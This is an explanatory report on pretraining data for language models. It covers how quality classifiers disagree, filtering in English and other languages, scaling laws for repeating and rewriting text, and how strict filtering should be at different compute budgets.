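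The lower-quality text in Nemotron-CC does not seem to have done much harm. After training on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset being tested, a model trained with all of Nemotron-CC scored 53.0 on MMLU and one trained with DCLM-Baseline scored 53.4. Averaged over ten tasks, Nemotron-CC was slightly ahead, 57.8 to 57.0. But 30% of the full Nemotron-CC is text rewritten by an AI model, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the rewritten text from that of the lower-quality text.

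### Do the filters agree on what is good?

Quality classifiers differ widely in the documents they pick, which suggests that quality is not a single property. Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one 2021 snapshot and found 11.4 million documents that at least one of them rated as high quality. The two agreed on only 10% of these. DCLM's classifier picked 22% of FineWeb-Edu's choices, and FineWeb-Edu's picked 16% of DCLM's.

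Mizrahi and colleagues report the same pattern in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, where three filters shared only 19% of their top-10% selections. The filters were DCLM's classifier and two versions of the team's benchmark-based ranking, one using ten standard benchmarks and the other 39 different ones. Three random selections would share 1%, so the filters do detect something in common, but most of what each one picks is not shared by all three.

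Agreement between filters is also a poor guide to how similar the resulting models are. The two benchmark-based versions agreed on 47% of documents but produced models with different strengths. DCLM's classifier and the 39-benchmark version produced nearly equal models, though they agreed on only 32%. Together, these two filters select 15% to 17% of the pool, depending on how the overlap is calculated.

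The differences become extreme when the filter has a narrow target. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected text that resembled HellaSwag questions, the model trained on it scored 61.5 on HellaSwag but only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. Selecting for MMLU instead gave 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU. A document can therefore be in the best tenth for one purpose and of little use for another. Even respected sources make poor general targets. Selecting pages similar to arXiv papers lowered the average score from 56.0 with no filtering to 52.6, and selecting pages similar to Wikipedia made no difference.

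Because quality classifiers disagree about which documents are good, developers can get more text by combining them. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues combined three classifiers and gave each document the best rank it received from any of them. The combination rated 25% of the tokens as high quality, while the three classifiers separately rated 9%, 11% and 14%. A model trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 over ten tasks, and the best model from a single classifier averaged 58.4. In a separate test, a model trained on the 8% of tokens selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier averaged 59.0. Relying on one classifier in this experiment would have missed roughly half or more of the text that was good enough. The models were too small to run short of data, so the experiment did not measure the main advantage of a larger selection.

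### Removing bad text

The usual explanation of a quality classifier is that it finds web pages resembling its good examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford, argues that this is mostly wrong. If a classifier learns perfectly from equal numbers of reference documents and web documents, its score for a document x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

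where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. Suppose one type of page makes up 10% of both. It scores 0.5. Another type makes up 0.3% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, and scores 0.75. The classifier prefers the second type, although the first is far more typical of the reference set. A document gets a high score largely by being unlike the ordinary web.

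The researchers tested whether stricter filtering makes the selected text more like the reference set, using models with 350 million parameters and several reference sets. For most reference sets, models trained on more strictly filtered text answered school science questions better. Their ability to predict the reference text generally improved at first and then declined, whereas it should have kept improving if the selected text were coming to resemble the reference set. With two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

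To find out why, the team divided one reference set into tenths by the classifier's scores. As filtering became stricter, the models' predictions kept improving on the highest-scoring tenths but became much worse on the lowest. The classifier had in effect filtered out the parts of its own reference set that looked like ordinary web pages. This was useful because the high-scoring parts were also the most similar to the benchmarks.

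In another experiment, the team used a classifier to select 20% of a web dataset as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of test questions correctly. The team then trained a second classifier with this set as its good examples and kept the top 1% of the web text. A model trained on that selection scored 53.8%, so the reference set was more useful for training a classifier than for training the model directly. However, part of the gain may come from keeping only 1% of the text instead of 20%.

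The paper also proposes a test of whether a ranking measures general quality. Training on better text should make a model better even at predicting worse text, because cleaner examples are easier to learn from. This mostly held when the team made text worse by shuffling the tokens in some documents. It did not hold for the classifier's rankings, which seem to reflect style and subject more than overall quality. A classifier's score is therefore good evidence that the lowest-ranked text is of little use, but weaker evidence that the text just below a 10% cut is worse than the text just above it.

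### Other languages

The English filter discards about 72% of DCLM-Pool's tokens, so the pass rates for English datasets leave out most of the web. If the rest of the pipeline kept 5.6% of the discarded text, as it does with English text, it would yield another 9.7 trillion tokens, two and a half times the size of DCLM-Baseline. The real amount is probably lower, because some discarded pages have no clear language and the tokenizer inflates the count for many others.

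Quality classifiers trained on English also work in other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes versions of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers built on a multilingual model, which represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways whatever their language. The researchers kept the top 10% of documents in English and 20 other languages and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Even filtering with a classifier trained only on English examples produced clearly better models than using unfiltered text.

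In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained a separate classifier for each language to filter FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. They used exam questions and human- or AI-written answers to instructions as examples of good text. The best models matched the unfiltered baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens. For Chinese, German and French, the best classifier gave better results when it kept 10% of the text than when it kept 15% or 20%.

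The results again depended on which texts the classifier learned from as good examples. Filtering with a classifier whose only good examples came from one collection of exam questions gave worse results than not filtering. The German part of that collection consists mainly of questions from driving tests.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used an AI model to translate pages in nine languages from three Common Crawl snapshots into English, then applied the Nemotron-CC classifiers and kept the pages with the two highest grades. This adds facts and writing that English pages may lack, but it doesn't help developers who need text in the original language.

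For smaller languages, the pass rate can depend more on how much text is available than on its quality. Messmer and colleagues wanted about 70 billion tokens per language for their experiments, so they had to keep 56% of the Arabic documents and 65% of the Danish ones. The improvement over unfiltered text was smaller than in the larger languages. The dataset they released nevertheless keeps 10% of documents in each of its 20 languages. For Danish, that is about 11 billion tokens if the documents are of average length, enough for compute-optimal training of a model with roughly half a billion parameters.

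## How repeating and rewriting text lowers the share

When filtering leaves too little text for a training run, the developer can train on the same text several times or have a language model rewrite it. Both methods reduce how much human writing the run needs, but each further pass helps less, and researchers disagree about how quickly the benefit shrinks.

### The repetition law

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed the formula that most later work starts from. They assumed that each repeat of a text teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before, which leads to

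effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs minus one, and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. Dividing by U gives the repetition multiplier:

multiplier = 1 + R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

The team's fit put R* at 15.4, so each epoch is worth about 6% less than the previous one. The multiplier is 2.0 after two epochs, 3.7 after four, 7.8 after ten and 15.2 after 40. It never exceeds 16.4. A multiplier of 4, the value used so far for the trillion-parameter model, takes about 4.3 epochs.

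Repeating text reduces the amount of text needed, but training takes more compute. A model trained for ten epochs learns as much as it would from one epoch on 7.8 times as much fresh text, so the repeated run takes 28% more compute for the same result. At 40 epochs, it takes 2.6 times as much compute as an equivalent run on fresh text.

The fit used 182 training runs on parts of the C4 dataset, with 7 million to 9 billion parameters and 1 to 500 epochs. In the largest comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. But the team left out runs in which extra epochs or parameters had made the model worse, because the formula only allows the benefit to level off, so the formula cannot predict when repetition starts to harm the model.

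The same researchers also found that replacing up to half of the training data with Python code left the average score on 19 language tasks unchanged. They suggest doubling a dataset by adding code and then training on the result for four epochs, which gives eight times as many training tokens as the original text.

### Other estimates of the multiplier

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) refitted the formula to both the older experiments and their own runs on FineWeb in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained their models at two strengths of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, making it harder for a model to memorize its data.

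| Training runs | R* | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 10 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, as published | 15.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted | 23.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

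The multipliers are almost the same at four epochs but differ by more than a factor of two at 40. The 40-epoch figures in the last two rows are extrapolations, because those runs stopped at 16 epochs.

The formula fits the runs with standard weight decay badly, because their loss often rises after too many epochs. Lovelace and colleagues replaced it with an equation that treats repeated tokens as fresh and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

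L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. This equation explained 95% of the variation among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the older formula. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%.

The researchers also tested their law by training models with the settings it predicted would work best. For 250 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the older law predicted that 500 million parameters and seven epochs would be best. A more detailed version of the new law, with four fitted constants, predicted 700 million parameters and five epochs. The larger model predicted text better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.9 instead of 23.9.

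Neither law is very informative about the largest runs. For a trillion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 5 trillion tokens, the four-constant version gives a penalty of 0.4 with standard weight decay, which would ruin the run, and 0.0005 with strong weight decay, which would be too small to notice. The largest model used in the fit had about a billion parameters, and the researchers say they cannot confirm that the exponents hold at the sizes developers use.

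Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of each size for one epoch on different amounts of text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as a run with repeated text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Five epochs at the compute-optimal ratio therefore give a multiplier of about 3, compared with 4.5 under the original law. These runs used no weight decay, so the figures are probably too low.

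Their results also suggest that overtrained models, which need more text, can repeat it more often. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, report the opposite. They let R* vary and found that it falls as models grow and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises:

R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

If this held for a model with a trillion parameters, no number of epochs would raise the multiplier above about 1.3, and the 20-trillion-token run would need over 15 trillion unique tokens. But the largest model tested had 600 million parameters, so this estimate extrapolates the fit to a model more than 1,600 times larger.

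Chai and Xiong object to the method because, where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fitted curve causes a large error in the estimated value of a token. When they applied the same kind of calculation to their own runs, the trend with tokens per parameter disappeared. Their direct measurements seem more trustworthy on this point, and the 0.5% difference at 8.7 billion parameters makes it unlikely that repetition becomes useless at slightly larger sizes. Still, nobody has published a comparable test on a model anywhere near a trillion parameters.

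The measured and fitted multipliers for four epochs range from about 2.5 to 3.8. With these multipliers, the trillion-parameter model would need 5.3 to 8 trillion unique tokens, or 2.2% to 3.3% of DCLM-Pool, compared with 2.1% for a multiplier of 4.

The best number of epochs also depends on the type of text. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong got the lowest loss on web text after about four epochs, and even 12 epochs were better than one. On code, the best number was about three, and 12 epochs were clearly worse than one. Repeating each part of the dataset several times in a row did far more harm than going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it.

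### Ten epochs of strictly filtered text

Most developers who repeat a filtered dataset could have used a larger, less filtered one instead. Fang and colleagues compared these options using DCLM-Baseline and DCLM-RefinedWeb, the roughly ten times larger dataset from which a classifier selected DCLM-Baseline. At several compute budgets, training for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline produced a better model than training for one epoch on DCLM-RefinedWeb, provided the researchers raised the weight decay.

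The next table gives the core-task scores of models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. More epochs mean fewer unique tokens.

| Epochs | Unique tokens (billions) | Default weight decay | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

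Using a tenth of the text causes a 6.1-point drop with the default weight decay and a 2.7-point drop with twice that weight decay. The researchers suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs, although that would mean tripling it at ten epochs, where doubling worked better.

At the default weight decay, repeating DCLM-Baseline could do worse than a single pass over the larger set when it had fewer unique tokens than compute-optimal training requires. Here the requirement is 252 billion, so every row below the first falls short, and the ten-epoch result depends on adjusting the weight decay. The filtered text kept its advantage through more repetitions when models were trained on more tokens per parameter, which fits Chai and Xiong's findings better than Qin and colleagues'.

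Training also made only one pass over the larger dataset. A developer with plenty of compute could repeat it too, and Fang and colleagues expect that a couple of passes over it would work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline very many times. They found no sign that better datasets tolerate more repetition.

DCLM-Baseline contains hidden duplicates, so a developer can't apply the ten-epoch figure to the whole dataset. Ten epochs over all of it would be about 38 passes over 1.0 trillion unique tokens. By the original law, that is equivalent to 15 trillion fresh tokens, half of what the dataset's total token count suggests.

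### Fixed data and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) examined how far repetition can go when compute is unlimited. They looked for the best model they could train using only 200 million tokens from the DCLM data.

With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best epoch count for each. With the weight decay tuned to values as high as 3.2, about 30 times the standard 0.1, the loss kept falling as the models grew. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and eight for the two larger ones.

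They lowered the loss further by training several models on the same text, each with a different starting point and document order, and averaging their predictions. In the fitted curves, the loss levels off at 3.43 for a single model as its size increases, and at 3.27 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as more are added. Making the models in the ensemble larger as well reduced the estimated limit further, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. The standard recipe already repeats its data, so this gain is in addition to the gain from ordinary repetition.

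An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, because every member has to process each token. The team therefore trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and this model kept 83% of the gain.

Estimates of the required share for today's largest runs shouldn't include the fivefold saving. The 200 million tokens are a hundred-thousandth of the 20 trillion in the trillion-parameter example, and the researchers' claim that the gain persists at larger scales is based on extrapolation. The saving also assumes far more compute per token than the developers of the largest runs have. The method is more promising for a small language or a specialized subject, where text runs out long before compute does.

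### Repeating the best documents more often

A developer can repeat some documents more often than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection's engineers, using a method from *Olmo 3*, sorted web text into twenty quality tiers and used a curve to set how often each tier appears in training. An ordinary filter is a special case in which the curve is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. The method needs a more capable classifier than a filter does, because the classifier has to rank documents reliably across the whole range of quality instead of just separating good from bad.

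Suppose a developer sorts 10 trillion tokens into four equal tiers by quality and uses the best tier four times, the second twice, the third once and the fourth not at all. The model trains on 17.5 trillion tokens drawn from 7.5 trillion unique ones. Under the original repetition law, these are worth 16.7 trillion fresh tokens, while repeating the same three tiers equally would give 17.1 trillion. The uneven schedule reduces the effective data by only 2% and draws more than half of the training tokens from the best quarter of the text.

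Experiments also suggest that concentrating repeats on fewer documents does little harm. When Chai and Xiong compared two schedules with the same number of repeated tokens, the more concentrated one had a slightly higher loss. Uneven repetition therefore helps only if the favored documents are good enough to more than offset that increase, which depends on the classifier.

Fang and colleagues found that repeating the best documents helps mainly when text is scarce. When they picked 138 billion tokens from all of DCLM-Baseline, taking one copy of each of the best documents worked as well as any form of repetition. They then reduced the pool to 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates. The best schedule now gave the top documents up to five copies and lower-ranked ones progressively fewer. The model scored 41.2 on the core tasks with this schedule and 40.4 when training was spread over as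 many good documents as possible, a gap small enough that it could be chance.

Some developers use the number of copies on the web as the measure of quality. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model whose developers removed duplicates, then repeated documents three times if they originally had a few copies and up to ten times if they had more than a thousand. They chose these numbers using judgment and small experiments. *FineWeb2* (2025) points out that such fixed numbers don't carry over to smaller languages, where documents have fewer copies. Its developers instead checked how often their filters rejected documents with each number of copies. Documents from the group with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times, and those from groups with above-average rates appear once. Pages with a single copy and the most heavily copied pages both tended to be worse.

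These schedules make the number of epochs harder to interpret. Olmo 3's developers trained their smaller model for one epoch on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, but that total already includes the extra copies of any documents they repeated when building the mix.

### Rewritten text

The other way to get more training text from the same documents is to have a language model rewrite them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common kinds of instruction. One asks for clear, well-organized prose in the style of Wikipedia, and the other asks for the page's content as questions and answers. The new model is then trained on the same facts in different words, which reduces the benefit of memorizing the wording. Rewriting can also make a badly written page usable when a filter would otherwise reject it.

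Rewritten versions are often shorter than the originals. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to turn web pages into encyclopedia articles. The pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the articles 708, so rewriting every page once adds only 57% to the token count.

Rewritten text already makes up a large part of some datasets. Su and colleagues' Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically compares instructions, rewriting models and source texts. The best combination was used to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

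It is unclear whether rewriting text works better than plain repetition. The data company DatologyAI compared the two in *BeyondWeb* (2025) for a training run that needs 20 billion tokens. It used 10 billion tokens of web text, repeated, as the lower bound and 20 billion tokens of fresh web text as the upper bound. The model trained with the company's own synthetic data scored 50.4% on average, compared with 46.2% for the model trained on fresh text. The company warns that not all synthetic text helps. Because it makes money from preparing training data, an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

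Qin and colleagues got a much less favorable result for rewriting. They had a small model with 1.7 billion parameters write up to 16 versions of each document, in formats such as tables and lists of frequently asked questions. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, rewriting beat repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, and repetition did better above about 190 million. For a 600-million-parameter model, they estimate from their fit that the multiplier can reach at most about 5 with repetition but only 1.7 with rewriting. The comparison leaves out the compute used to write the new versions, which would count further against rewriting.

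The quality of the rewriting may explain much of the disagreement. A small model can garble a document or leave out most of its detail, while a stronger one can add knowledge from its own training. The two groups also measured different things. DatologyAI reported benchmark scores, which rise when the training text resembles the questions. Qin and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict ordinary documents, although their models' benchmark scores closely tracked that measure. For now, it seems safer to treat rewritten text as a supplement to repetition than to assume it is worth as much as fresh text.

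There is little evidence on how much rewritten text is too much. Qin and colleagues saw the benefit level off as they added more of it, but their formula couldn't have shown harm, because it doesn't allow a token's value to fall below zero. They credit the *Demystifying* study with finding that training was 5 to 10 times as fast with about 30% rephrased text in the mixture. Upstage got a working model using 64% synthetic text in the later phases of Solar Open, but a smaller share might have given a better one.

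### Counting rewritten tokens

Like other synthetic text, rewritten tokens don't count as unique human text, but the documents they came from do, even if the developer trains only on the rewritten versions. For example, dividing all 6.3 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, including the rewritten ones, by the distinct text in Common Crawl would give 4.8% instead of 3.4% and overstate how much usable human text the developers found.

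The amount to subtract from the training tokens is the rewritten text's value in fresh tokens. Including the rewritten text in the repetition multiplier as well would subtract it twice. Its value often decides whether a dataset is large enough. By the original law, four epochs over the 4.4 trillion human-written tokens in Nemotron-CC are worth 16.4 trillion fresh tokens, slightly short of the 20 trillion the trillion-parameter model needs. If the developer also repeats the rewritten part four times, the dataset is large enough only if a rewritten token is worth at least about half as much as a human-written one.

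## How strict the filter should be at a given compute budget

A developer who is short of good text can also loosen the filter. This makes the model worse if the filter already keeps at least the optimal share of the text, but several groups have found signs that this share rises with compute. If so, the largest training runs should use looser filters even when good text is plentiful. Researchers disagree about how fast the optimal share rises and whether it ever reaches 100%, meaning no filtering at all.

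### Image-caption models

Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that very strict filtering could make a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. Gao guessed that a filter measures only a rough stand-in for quality, so selecting too hard for it eventually hurts performance.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter strictness depends on the compute budget. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose image and caption match best. When training processed 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filtered set gave clearly better accuracy than the unfiltered pool. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered pool gave better accuracy. By then, a model trained on the filtered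 set had seen each pair about 35 times, while one trained on the whole pool had seen each pair only three or four times.

They explained this with a law in which the model's error falls with the number of pairs processed, n:

error = a × n^b + d

The exponent b measures how useful the data is, with more negative values meaning more useful data. It was −0.18 for the top 10% of the pool and −0.10 for the pairs ranked between 30% and 40%. Each repeat of the same data moves b closer to zero, and after four epochs the top 10% was less useful than fresh pairs from the lower band. On one image-recognition test, the law predicted that keeping the top 10% was best up to 100 million pairs processed, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% after that.

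In these experiments, repetition raised the best rate. The numbers don't apply directly to language models, since developers often train image-caption models for 30 to 40 epochs. Image-caption models also learn by comparing pairs, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size, so a larger pool might tolerate more repeats.

### Looser filters without repetition

Mizrahi and colleagues tested whether the best rate also rises for language models trained on fresh text throughout in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They trained over 500 models on 11 datasets, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and compute budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. They compared degrees of strictness using four versions of Nemotron-CC, from the top 3% to the whole dataset.

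For each version, they fitted equations that predict benchmark accuracy from model size and training tokens. They then repeated the fits on thousands of random resamples of the training runs and counted how often each rate gave the best compute-optimal model. The top 3% won most often below 10²¹ FLOP, the top 10% around 10²² and the top 30% beyond 10²³. The best rate, in percent, roughly followed

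best rate = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. The same experiment on DCLM-RefinedWeb gave a slower rise:

best rate = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best rate on Nemotron-CC | Best rate on DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |
| 10²⁵ | 71% | 19% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 189% | 33% |

The formulas give smooth values, so these values differ a little from the tested rates. For example, at 10²³ FLOP the formula for Nemotron-CC gives 22%, while the closest of the four tested rates is 30%.

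The two fits agree at small scale but are useless as a guide to the largest runs. At Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the DCLM-RefinedWeb fit gives a third as the share of the pool to keep, while the Nemotron-CC fit gives an impossible 189%. The Nemotron-CC fit passes 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the DCLM-RefinedWeb fit at about 1.4 × 10³⁰. The fits are based on models trained with at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the researchers say another kind of curve might work better as the share kept approaches 100%.

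The assumption of unlimited text also fails well before 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a compute-optimal run at 20 tokens per parameter needs more text than either pool has left after filtering at the best rate.

Other filters had already reduced both pools, so even a rate of 100% would not mean training on raw web text. DCLM-RefinedWeb contains about a tenth of the tokens in DCLM-Pool, so 33% of it is about 3.3% of the raw pool. Nemotron-CC also includes AI-rewritten versions of its worst documents, so a looser filter lets in better text than it otherwise would. That may be why the best rate rises faster there.

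### Model size matters more than training length

When Mizrahi and colleagues fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it on more tokens, the best rate rose much more slowly, as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. They saw it shift from 3% to 10%, but not to 30% at budgets below 10²⁴ FLOP.

Combining this with the first fit gives a rough idea of what drives the rise. In compute-optimal training on Nemotron-CC, the best rate grows as C^0.25. Parameters and tokens each grow as C^0.5, so if the best rate is a product of powers of the two, it must be proportional to

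N^0.37 × D^0.13

Doubling the number of parameters then raises the best retention rate by 29%, while doubling the number of tokens raises it by 9%. This suggests that overtrained models need stricter filters. At fixed compute, overtraining by a factor of 30 lowers the best rate by about a third, even though the run needs more text.

More training reduces the advantage of filtering. With 140 billion training tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0 on ten benchmarks when trained on all of DCLM-RefinedWeb and 61.0 when trained on the text DCLM's classifier selected. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the scores were 63.3 and 64.8. The gap could have narrowed partly because gains get harder as scores rise. On MMLU, the classifier's advantage was still more than eight points after the longer training.

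### A null result

Nait Saada and colleagues report a similar experiment in an appendix to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a 32-trillion-token web dataset, with ordinary quality classifiers trained on several reference sets. The best rate varied with compute, but they saw no clear trend after allowing for noise in the benchmark scores. They think extrapolation probably explains the difference from Mizrahi and colleagues' result.

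That explanation fits the 30% figure, which lies beyond the tested range, but it fits the shift from 3% towards 10% less well, because that shift began within the range. Scale could explain more of the difference. The largest training setup listed in the paper, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, requires about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Between 10¹⁹ FLOP and that level, Mizrahi and colleagues' formulas predict a rise from 2–3% to only 5–7%, which noise in the scores could easily hide.

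The filters also had different targets. Nait Saada and colleagues selected text by comparing it with reference sets, while Mizrahi and colleagues selected text similar to the benchmarks. The null result is therefore a reason to doubt the exact exponents, but it is weak evidence about runs a hundred thousand times larger.

### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri and colleagues took the more extreme case of unlimited compute and asked which text gives the best model. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool, made filtered copies of them, and trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They kept lengthening the runs, repeating the text as needed, until the results stopped improving or they ran out of compute. They also tuned the weight decay for each model to limit the harm from repetition.

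One experiment on the smallest pool compared unfiltered text with five filtered versions, which ranged from single rules such as the English filter to the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. Each model was scored on how well it predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic dataset. Unfiltered text did worst at first. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool achieved the best result.

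The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, behaved differently. After 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 epochs, it still did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on text from the four looser filters. The researchers saw no sign that training on unfiltered text would ever catch up.

This test put unfiltered text at a disadvantage, because the test texts were in English and about 72% of the pool's tokens fail the English filter. The full DCLM-Baseline pipeline was also at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, so the researchers trained on 100 million tokens from that pipeline, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. Models trained on the unfiltered pool still did better when they were large enough and trained for long enough. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar.

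### Adding junk on purpose

The same researchers added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool to see how much bad text a model can tolerate. One was random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. As models got larger, the harm from random strings shrank until the results nearly matched those of the clean pool, and a small amount even helped. A model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them after about 11 billion training tokens, unless there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The researchers expected even that mixture to do better than ordinary text alone with longer training.

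Shuffled pages still contain information because related words stay on the same page, so a shuffled page about France still mentions Paris. The shuffled pages were also new to the model, which had already seen the ordinary text many times. The experiment shows that a model can learn even from shuffled pages when ordinary text is scarce, but a developer with plenty of fresh text would have little reason to add them.

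The shuffled text also did some harm. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers measured only how well the model predicted the first word or word fragment of a document. No earlier text shows whether the document is shuffled, so the model's prediction has to allow for both possibilities.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple theory of why size matters. They imagine a linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks, each with its own kind of input. The model's rank, r, limits how many independent patterns it can represent. Its avoidable error is

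σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … 

where the σ's measure the strength of each pattern, from strongest to weakest. A model with too low a rank has to drop the weakest patterns, so junk can push out something useful. With enough rank, the error is zero and the junk does no harm. The theory assumes that the tasks' inputs never overlap and that training data is unlimited, so it is an illustration more than a prediction for real models.

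### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP

Models need more training on larger pools before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one epoch on the unfiltered 670-million-token pool to beat the best result from text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. It needed about three epochs on a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten on a pool of 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as many training tokens. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text eventually gave better results on the smallest pool but apparently never would on the largest.

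The researchers used these crossover points to estimate how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool. For each combination of model size and pool size, they found the smallest number of training tokens at which training on the unfiltered pool beats every run of the same model on the RefinedWeb text, no matter how long the run. They then extrapolated in two ways.

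The first method assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, roughly DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio for active parameters. This determines each model's training tokens and compute. The researchers used the measured crossovers to estimate the pool size at which that amount of training is just enough. They then fitted a line to pool size and compute on logarithmic scales and used it to estimate the compute for a pool of 240 trillion tokens.

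The other method fixes training at four epochs. For each model, the researchers found the pool size at which unfiltered text outperforms filtered text after exactly four epochs, calculated the compute, and extended the line in the same way.

Both methods give about 10³⁰ FLOP, but they describe very different runs:

| Fixed quantity | Parameters (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Epochs | Tokens per parameter |
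|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 | 10,000 | 42 | 600 |
| Four epochs | 174 | 960 | 4 | 5.5 |

These figures follow from the compute formula, with the estimate taken as exactly 10³⁰. The agreement between the two methods is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one training recipe. But both methods use the same crossover points, so they share any errors in those points.

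GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, about a thousandth of 10³⁰ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around early 2031, but that pace is already very expensive to maintain.

### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. The longest runs took two or three days on eight GPUs, which is at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the estimate is for hundreds of millions of times more compute. The fitted lines have R² above 0.99, but each has at most five points because there were only five model sizes. Some crossovers were predicted from loss curves that had not yet crossed.

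The estimate also compares models of the same size. A developer with RefinedWeb text could spend the same compute on a larger model trained for fewer epochs, which might delay the crossover. The comparison at larger pool sizes covers only RefinedWeb's filtering rules, so it doesn't show when unfiltered text would beat a better-chosen selection.

Mohri and colleagues list several other limits, which affect the estimate in different ways.

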